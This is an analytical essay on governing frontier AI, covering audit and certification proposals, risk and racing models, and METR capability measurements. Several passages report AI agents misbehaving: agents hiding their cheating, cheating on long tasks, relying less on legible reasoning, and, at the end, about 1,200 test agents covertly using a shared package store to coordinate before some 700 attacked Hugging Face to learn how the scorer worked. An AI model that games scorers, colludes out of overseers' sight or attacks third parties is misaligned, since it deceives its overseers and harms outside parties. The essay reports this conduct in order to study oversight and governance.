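Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would see the unredacted version and publish a review. A government agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found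 a significant risk of catastrophe. Possible penalties include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but the framework does not make a developer wait for a favourable evaluation before each release. It is still stronger than OpenAI's proposal from eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

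The main difficulty with any power to block releases is the quality of the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 new models are too dangerous to release. If the tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones, the regulator will block 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. Six of every seven blocked models would be safe, so developers could fairly complain, and the regulator would come under pressure to relent. Blocking only models that failed two independent tests of this accuracy would reduce the number of safe models blocked to about 10, but it would let through about seven dangerous models instead of four. Blocking models after one failed test may still be right, because delaying a safe model for a few months does far less harm than a catastrophe.

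Governments might also misuse the power. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

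The government can already force a model off the market without a certification system, and it has done so using export controls, which are rules about who may receive a technology. The argument for Amodei's proposal is partly that it would limit such decisions. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court, and that it might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Restricting the agency to listed violations would prevent arbitrary decisions, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if an evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own experts could see.

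Amodei also acknowledges the objection that regulators often lack the knowledge to write good rules, and that detailed rules can miss the risks that matter. In Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, unimportant items on a fixed list of requirements can end up taking 95% of the effort. In response, he proposes confining the law to four dangers and letting the agency revise its guidance.

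Approval before release also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a check at release would not have prevented the attack. A government also cannot recall a model whose parameters anyone can download, so withdrawing approval later would not undo the release.

### Regulatory markets

Amodei leaves open whether a government agency or authorised private organisations should do the testing. Hadfield and Clark argue for private organisations, whose customers would include Clark's employer, Anthropic. They say that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly, while industry standards bodies have no democratic authority to settle questions of value. For example, an international technical report on bias in AI offers statistical measures of a harm that societies normally leave to courts and elected legislatures.

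In their design, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. Private regulators develop ways of achieving it and apply for licences. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and convenience. To keep them from competing on leniency, the government checks their results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

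Hadfield and Clark apply the design to the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which developers had to hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would license companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model would not give terrorists significant help. The group would decide what counted as high confidence, re-examine licensed companies often and replace this general standard with more specific measures as the science improved. Hadfield and Clark expect the guaranteed demand to attract investors and engineers to a field that governments would struggle to staff.

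The design also lets countries set different requirements for licensing regulators. One country might license regulators that inspect training data, and another might accept only those that test a model's outputs. A developer could hire a regulator licensed in both countries and go through one process instead of two.

Legislators have begun to adopt parts of the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the FRONTIER Act would require audits by licensed verifiers. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. A California bill that offered fuller protection failed this session. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensed verifiers, describes a House bill that would let an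 attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, and proposes compulsory insurance instead. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight and little liability for their errors before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that government watch the regulators closely, which should be easier than watching every AI company. Anthropic's framework adds that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which is similar to the remedy that worked in Gujarat.

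There may also be too few frontier AI companies to support a competitive market for private regulators. Six companies signed the White House accord. If three private regulators shared them equally, each would have two clients, and a regulator that offended one would risk losing half its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI.

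The government can judge a private regulator by its results only if there are enough results to count. Crashes are frequent enough to show which regulator oversees the safer driverless cars. But waiting for biological attacks to find out which regulator tests models badly would be unacceptable, so the government would need experts who could judge the tests directly. The market for private regulators was meant to reduce the government's need for such experts. It therefore suits driverless cars, and perhaps dosing agents, better than the worst risks from frontier models.

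### Certificates that misled

Certifiers in other industries have failed in ways that bear on both proposals. The economist Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not, using separate data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

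Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, so dishonest sites could get the seal easily, and they had the most to gain from looking respectable. By contrast, sites certified under a stricter Better Business Bureau programme were slightly more trustworthy than sites in general. For AI, the danger is greatest with voluntary labels that are easy to obtain. If every vendor must pass the same assessment, bad vendors cannot be over-represented among the applicants, although a weak assessment will still let them through.

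The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how a management-system certificate can fail. It sold breast implants with the CE mark but filled many with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder admitted that staff hid the evidence before visits. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, about 300,000 women had received the implants.

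The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. An AI developer could deceive a certifier more easily than PIP did, by showing it one version of a model and selling another, unless the certifier could check that the version on sale was the one it had examined.

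The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, although it had the power to refuse. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, a practice Downer had described a decade earlier. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Hadfield and Clark add that government inspectors had repeatedly reported weaknesses in the FAA's oversight before the crashes, and that the agency was badly underfunded.

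This complicates Amodei's use of the FAA as a model, because regulators need good information to use their power to block well. But the 737 MAX also shows an advantage of a regulator with real authority. Once the evidence was clear, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it fly again in the United States for 20 months.

### Stroke centres in New York

Certification can also identify better providers. New York State designates some hospitals as stroke centres if they meet standards in areas such as specialist staff, brain scans and fast treatment. *Association Between Stroke Center Hospitalization for Acute Ischemic Stroke and Mortality* (Xian, Holloway and colleagues, 2011) studied about 31,000 patients, roughly half of whom went to a designated centre. Within 30 days, 10.1% of patients at the centres had died, compared with 12.5% at other hospitals. The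 centres gave clot-dissolving drugs to 4.8% of patients, and the other hospitals gave them to 1.7%.

Healthier patients might have gone to the designated centres. The researchers adjusted for this by using where patients lived, which affects their treatment because ambulances tend to go to a nearby hospital, but has little to do with how ill they are. After the adjustment, the death rate at the designated centres was 2.5 percentage points lower, or one fewer death for every 40 patients. The centres did no better with heart attacks or internal bleeding, which suggests that they were better at treating strokes specifically, rather than better hospitals overall.

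The study does not prove that designation improved the hospitals, since some may already have been good at treating strokes, but a patient choosing a hospital does not need to know which explanation is right. Three conditions probably helped make designation a useful guide: doctors already knew which treatments saved lives, the standard covered those treatments, and strokes were common enough for researchers to check the results. Certification of a dosing agent for heart failure could meet all three conditions, but no certificate for preventing catastrophes from frontier models could meet them today.

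### AI labels and users' trust

Even a sound certificate helps users only if they respond to it sensibly. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Scharowski, 2024) includes a study of how labels affect people with no expertise in AI. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, asking how much they would trust AI and how willing they would be to use it in various situations, with and without a label showing that auditors had approved it. The label raised trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high, as they would be with a dosing agent. In the interviews, labels eased people's worries about privacy more readily than their worries about how well the AI performed.

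Scharowski argues that labels could increase warranted trust. The survey shows that labels increase trust, but it could not test whether the extra trust was warranted, because participants judged descriptions of AI systems rather than working systems of different quality. A worthless label with the same design would presumably have raised trust about as much, and TRUSTe's seal may have had this effect on visitors to bad websites. The experiment Jacovi and colleagues propose could settle the question if researchers let a real certifier decide which versions of a system earned a label.

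## Whether the two agendas replace or strengthen each other

A certifier can only judge the agents that developers submit, so the danger to a hospital depends on how many of those agents are unsafe and how many of the unsafe ones the certifier catches. Technical work can change the first number. A small model with invented figures shows how the two numbers combine.

### A model with two numbers

Let *q* be the share of candidate systems that are unsafe, and let *s* be the detection rate, meaning the share of unsafe systems that a check catches. If every system the check catches stays off the market, the chance that a candidate is unsafe and reaches users anyway is

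*q* × (1 − *s*).

With *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.7, this is 6%. Developers could cut it to 3% by halving *q* to 0.1, and auditors could do the same by raising *s* to 0.85.

In this model, each agenda lowers the marginal value of the other. Halving *q* from 0.2 to 0.1 prevents three unsafe releases per 100 candidates if the check catches 70% of unsafe systems, but only 1.5 if it catches 85%. Raising *s* from 0.7 to 0.85 prevents three unsafe releases per 100 candidates when a fifth of them are unsafe, but 1.5 when a tenth are. With a perfect check, safer candidates would prevent no further harm. The proportional effect of each agenda doesn't depend on the other, since halving *q* always halves the remaining risk, but the number of people harmed depends on the absolute risk.

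A regulator might care most about the 6%, because it is responsible for everything that developers submit. A hospital needs to know how likely an agent is to be unsafe once it has passed, and that also depends on how many safe agents pass. Suppose the check wrongly blocks 10% of safe systems. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are unsafe and 60 of those pass, while 720 of the 800 safe ones pass. The chance that an agent that passed is unsafe is

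60 / (60 + 720) ≈ 7.7%.

If the check wrongly blocked half of the safe systems, the same 60 unsafe agents would pass, but the hospital's risk would rise to 13%.

The table gives the chance that an agent on the market is unsafe, with false alarms at 10% wherever there is a check.

| Unsafe share of candidates | No check | Check catches 70% | Check catches 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
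| 10% | 10% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Suppose the hospital will switch on an agent only if this chance is below 5%. If a fifth of candidates are unsafe and nobody checks them, the hospital will refuse. Halving the unsafe share would lower the chance to 10%, and adding the 70% check instead would lower it to 7.7%, both still too high. Doing both would lower it to 3.6%, and the hospital could use the agent. Either agenda can therefore substitute for the other in preventing harm, but both may be needed before anyone has good enough grounds to rely on the product. This depends on the threshold and the quality of the check, since a check that caught 85% of unsafe agents would be enough by itself.

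### Which flaws technical work removes

The model treats *q* and *s* as independent, but technical work can change both. Suppose half of the unsafe candidates have obvious flaws, which the check catches 95% of the time, and the other half have subtle flaws, which it catches 45% of the time. Its overall detection rate is still 70%. If developers eliminate the obvious flaws, *q* falls to 0.1, but the check catches 45% of the remaining unsafe candidates, so the risk of an unsafe release falls only from 6% to 5.5%. If they eliminate the subtle flaws instead, the risk falls to 0.5%.

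Developers will usually find the obvious flaws first, so having fewer unsafe candidates may reduce risk much less than the basic model predicts. Some training could even turn obvious flaws into subtle ones, as when Baker and colleagues' agents learned to hide their cheating.

Other technical work improves the checks. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund research on making AI companies easier to audit. One idea is to have an AI system analyse records that are too sensitive for auditors to read. Another is to monitor deployed systems automatically, so that an audit's findings expire once the system has changed too much for them to apply. If such research raised *s* while other work lowered *q*, the risk in the basic model would fall from 6% to 1.5%.

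### The market for lemons

Checks can also affect *q*, because they change what developers gain from making a safe product. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why sellers may gain little from quality that buyers cannot see. In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so both sides could gain from the sale of every car.

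But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. If the price falls, the owners of the better remaining cars won't sell either. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer on average, so nobody trades.

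A vendor of dosing agents could face a similar problem. If hospitals judge agents by the market average, a vendor that spends millions on safety improves the average slightly and shares the benefit with its competitors. A check can give it a private reward. Let *B* be what a vendor earns from a release and *f* the rate of false alarms. A safe agent passes with probability 1 − *f* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *s*, so making an unsafe agent safe raises the vendor's expected earnings by

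(*s* − *f*) × *B*.

If *B* is $10 million, a check with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate makes it worthwhile for the vendor to spend up to $6 million on safety. Raising the detection rate to 85% increases this to $7.5 million. A check that passed safe and unsafe agents equally often would give the vendor no reason to spend anything, however strict it looked. Better audits in Gujarat led industrial plants to pollute less, which suggests that checks can change conduct.

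Akerlof's result depends on sellers knowing more than buyers, but an AI developer may not know whether its own model is safe. In Akerlof's example, when buyers and sellers share the same uncertain estimate of quality, trade continues at a price that reflects that estimate. Trade in dosing agents would therefore continue if developers and buyers were equally uncertain about safety, but developers would still have little reason to invest in safety that nobody could detect.

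Akerlof describes remedies other than inspection. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, and brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. Both could work for dosing errors that hospitals notice, but they would do little about a flaw that appears once in ten years, because by then the vendor may have sold thousands of copies.

### Races between developers

Competition can raise *q* even when developers know how to build safer systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

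A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*. It also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of

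*μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at 1 if this is higher. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams create a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halving the enmity removes the danger with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

In this model, both agendas can improve the outcome. When *μ* is high, teams gain little by skimping on safety, so technical work that makes safe systems almost as quick to build as unsafe ones would reduce the temptation to skimp. A check that blocked unsafe systems would also reduce it, because a team would gain nothing by finishing first with a product it could not release. But the check has to bind every serious competitor, or it will mainly slow the teams that accept it.

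In the model, with two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. An auditor might therefore make the race more dangerous by publishing how capable each developer's AI systems are.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. If firms can hide progress until they deploy it, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ largely because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, whereas these firms watch each other and react. Real developers release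 models often and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems a better guide to what auditors should disclose.

There is less evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. A company's board has more at stake than a participant in a game, but it also has more to lose by falling behind.

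The number of competitors matters in newer models too. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which each additional firm leads the others to spend a larger share of their resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. A firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down as well. Audits could help make such a commitment convincing, a benefit that would not appear in a model that counted only the unsafe systems they caught.

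Competition can also slow developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms rush when being first brings a large advantage, but may hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. A vendor of dosing agents might well prefer to let a competitor make the early mistakes.

### When safer systems encourage bolder use

Safety improvements can also lead people to take more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument in 1975 about US car safety rules. If a device makes crashes less harmful, drivers may drive faster. Peltzman concluded that this response had cancelled the rules' effect on total deaths, partly because more pedestrians died.

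Economists still disagree about the size of the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the devices' protection appeared to far outweigh it. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Its original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real reduction in serious injuries. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his own study "primitive" but says that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

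To include this response in the model, let *L* be the harm that an unsafe system does once people use it. The expected harm per candidate is

*q* × (1 − *s*) × *L*.

If better training halves *q* and hospitals respond by giving the agent twice as many patients, *L* doubles and the expected harm stays the same. That may still be a good result, because twice as many patients get the treatment. Bolder use is harder to defend when the people at risk gain little from it, as with pedestrians or the victims of a cyberattack.

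Certificates can also encourage less cautious use. If doctors stop checking doses because an agent is certified, *L* rises whether or not the certifier has caught any unsafe agents, so a worthless label does only harm.

### Safety breakthroughs in a competitive market

Robert Trager and colleagues applied a similar idea to technology races in 2022. The research group Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of their model, explains it with a curve showing the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research moves the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But companies can also use the breakthrough to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk. If competition is strong enough, this may cancel out the entire safety gain.

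This does not happen if companies already build systems so powerful that further performance is prohibitively expensive. They then can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so they keep it. The model therefore implies, oddly, that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are more likely to have reached this limit. For more cautious companies, small improvements may not reduce risk, and only large ones are sure to.

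Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out that safety research may also raise the performance limit. This omission could matter a great deal, because a method that makes an agent follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful. In that case, even reckless companies would lose some of the safety gain.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to show how much faster racing could offset gains from safety research. In the model, three developers divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Racing at full speed, they face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers did not react, the chance would fall to 63%.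 Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. For larger improvements in the productivity of safety research, this reaction cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

Gan also considers what the audits in the White House accord could achieve. If they led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The developers would still race, because the accord does not limit their speed. If a common rule also set the pace of research for all of them, the chance would fall to 4%. Almost all of that improvement would come from the rule, which would lower the chance to about 6% even if the share used for safety stayed at 5%.

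These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, including the 75% starting risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. Each developer in the model also fixes its research share in advance. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other and find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. One reason is that a firm keeping pace with safety can then advance more quickly, so it gives up less by holding back. But even with very fast safety progress, firms may still race because each expects the other to.

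Across these models, offsetting reduces the benefit of technical work most when competition is intense and no rule limits how developers use their safety gains. If a rule kept the developers in Gan's model at their original pace, the 25% improvement in safety research would bring the risk down to 63% instead of 66%. The basic model leaves out this way for institutions to strengthen technical work because its numbers are fixed. Under the much stricter common rule, the same improvement would lower the risk only from 5.8% to 4.9%, because the rule would already have removed most of the risk.

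### Work that serves both agendas

Some projects lower *q* and raise *s* at once. Brundage, Avin and colleagues' 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* organised many of these around verifiable claims, which are precise enough for outsiders to test against evidence. "Our agent is safe" is too vague, but outsiders can test "This version gave no dangerous dose in 30,000 graded cases" if they can examine the version, the cases and the grading. The report recommended independent audits and rewards for people who find flaws, along with technical work on interpretability, records of how developers build their systems, and secure hardware.

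Researchers often call the technical part of such work technical AI governance. Its projects affect the model's two numbers differently.

| Work | Effect on unsafe candidates (*q*) | Effect on detection (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that reveal a model's hidden aims | Developers can correct the aims before release | Auditors can find aims that ordinary tests miss |
| Test cases that resemble real use | Developers can find and fix more failures | Auditors can catch failures that would appear on the ward |
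| Records that nobody can secretly alter | Little direct effect | Auditors can confirm which version customers use |
| Better training methods | Fewer models have flaws | Detection may get worse if the remaining flaws are subtler |

A tool that serves both agendas can lose some of its value if developers and auditors use it in the same way. Suppose 20% of a vendor's candidate agents are unsafe, and the vendor screens them with a test that catches 70% of unsafe agents and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. Of the agents that pass, 7.7% are unsafe. If the auditor repeats the same test, they will all pass again and the hospital will learn nothing new. A different test of the same quality, with unrelated errors, would reduce the unsafe share of approved agents to 2.7%.

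Auditors should share their general methods with developers but keep some test cases private. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect audit criteria from gaming.

Shared tools make it harder to label a researcher's work as technical or institutional. Someone building a detector for hidden aims in AI models might write the same code at Anthropic, METR or a university. The detector's effect on users would depend on who could run it and see the results.

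## How each agenda fails when capabilities rise quickly

A detector that finds hidden aims in this year's models may fail on next year's. By then, an audit that relied on the detector may describe a model that nobody uses. Gains in capability can therefore weaken technical and institutional work at the same time, and the damage depends on how fast the gains come.

### How fast capabilities are rising

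The best-known measure of progress is METR's "time horizon". METR works out how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work by itself. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

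The best models' time horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, it grows eightfold in a year. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses different tasks and estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months. It also shows five models setting successive records in the ten months after April 2025.

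Even specialists have underestimated the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, that already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months before it. The 95% confidence interval for the new figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

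*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, which changed the trend's doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability.

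A more serious criticism is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's comparison is probably the better guide to messy work such as planning research. The benchmark trend may be more accurate for hacking, where an agent can immediately see whether an attack worked.

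Progress may also be speeding up. In a heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

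Completing long tasks half the time does not make a model dependable. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a ruinous error in every minute of a task's length. If it completes 12-hour tasks half the time, it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR does not publish the task lengths at which models succeed 99% of the time, because measuring them would take many more tasks. Developers can therefore release agents that can complete day-long jobs before anyone knows which jobs the agents do reliably.

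### Safety methods that stop working

Many safety methods depend on the model being unable to do something. Developers sandbox an agent because they expect it not to find a way out, and they read its written reasoning because they expect it to need to reason in writing. A stronger model can overcome either limit without any sign that the method has failed. Mythos 5.2, for instance, needs written reasoning less than earlier Claude models did.

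Some failures appear only at a new level of ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent must get 20 steps right to break into a computer system. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it will succeed in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, so 500 tests would probably include no successful break-in. At 90% per step, it will succeed in 12% of attempts. Testers who counted only complete break-ins would see the danger appear suddenly, although skill at each step had risen steadily. They could get an earlier warning by measuring single steps, if they knew which steps mattered.

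Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to cheat. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which summarizes METR's pilot with four developers, reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. A developer that had tuned its checks on ten-minute tasks might have seen little of this cheating.

Copies of a model share its flaws. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of a monoculture, in which one or a few models dominate and a subtle flaw becomes widespread. Rapid progress probably adds to this risk, because it gives customers more reason to switch to the newest model. If every hospital moved to a better dosing agent in the same month, they would all acquire its faults at once.

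The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 showed that safety does not have to decline as capability rises. But a developer has to build at least an early version of a new model before it can find out whether a safety method still works on that model. With a new record-setting model every two months, the developer has little time to act on what it finds before a competitor's next release.

### Audits that go out of date

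An audit can be accurate on the day the auditor finishes and wrong a few weeks later. Suppose material changes to a system arrive at random at an average rate of λ per month, and audits take place every *T* months. The chance that nothing material has changed *t* months after an audit is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the period until the next audit gives the share of the time for which the latest audit still describes the current system:

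(1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

If a material change comes every two months on average, λ is 0.5. The last column of the table assumes that auditors need a month to publish their findings, which multiplies each figure by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

| Time between audits | Audit is current, if published at once | Audit is current, if published after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17% | 10% |
| 3 months | 52% | 31% |
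| 1 month | 79% | 48% |

If changes came every month instead, a quarterly audit published at once would be current only 32% of the time.

Auditors can keep their findings current more of the time by starting an audit whenever the system changes. The findings are then out of date only while the latest change is being audited. If each audit takes two weeks, they would be current about 78% of the time, compared with 49% for two-week audits on a fixed two-month schedule, which would require roughly the same amount of work. The weakness, as with the EU's rule on substantial modifications, is that the developer may call a change minor.

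The formula is also too harsh in treating every old finding as worthless after a material change. Some findings, such as whether the board reads safety reports, are about the company and can still hold when the model changes. If the company itself changes in such ways once a year on average, a yearly audit describes it correctly 63% of the time. Yearly audits are therefore much better suited to assessing a developer's management than its latest model.

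### Slow laws and scarce experts

Legislatures act more slowly than auditors. The EU has postponed its requirements for uses such as hiring by 16 months, and if the four-month doubling continues, the time horizon will grow 16-fold during the delay. Amodei worries that even the early policy measures of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology. Courts are slow too. A two-year lawsuit would span six doublings, and by the end the model in dispute might no longer be on sale. The judgment could still compensate victims and warn other developers, but it would come too late to make that model safer.

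Experts are scarce as well. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks. A single time-horizon measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR warns that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited, and in the summer of 2026 its list of unmeasured models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

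Even experts who have examined a developer closely may not be able to tell whether it has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably met it already. However, METR's confidence interval includes values above and below two, so the published evidence does not establish whether Anthropic has met the threshold. A rule that took effect only at a precise multiple would leave much room for argument while progress continued.

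### Rules tied to the wrong quantity

Many rules for frontier AI depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or on what the model could do in tests before release. Goemans and colleagues argue that such rules become less effective when new abilities come from what people do with a model afterwards. They call these improvements non-model gains and distinguish three sources:

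- **Inference gain** comes from using more computing power each time the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working.
- **Systems gain** comes from tools, instructions and teams of agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software.
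- **Asset gain** comes from resources that the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute.

A vendor could let its dosing agent work ten times as long on each decision, or connect it to the hospital pharmacy so that it could place orders. Neither step changes the model's parameters, so a certificate for the model might stay valid while the agent became much more powerful. Similarly, Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt a developer whose largest model fell just below the training threshold, even if running that model with more computing power made it as dangerous as one above the threshold.

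Systems gains are especially hard to control because they are often cheap and anyone can copy a successful arrangement of tools. No developer can test every arrangement before release, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, and that developers keep monitoring after release. They also want governments to consider rules for AI companies, cloud providers, agents and the systems that other companies build on frontier models.

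Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, and some of their proposals would spread duties to other companies. But they do not propose abolishing rules for models, and they accept that many of the alternatives face legal and technical obstacles. Their argument also supports Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors should examine a whole company, since auditors could then notice new tools as well as new models.

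### The break-ins of July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

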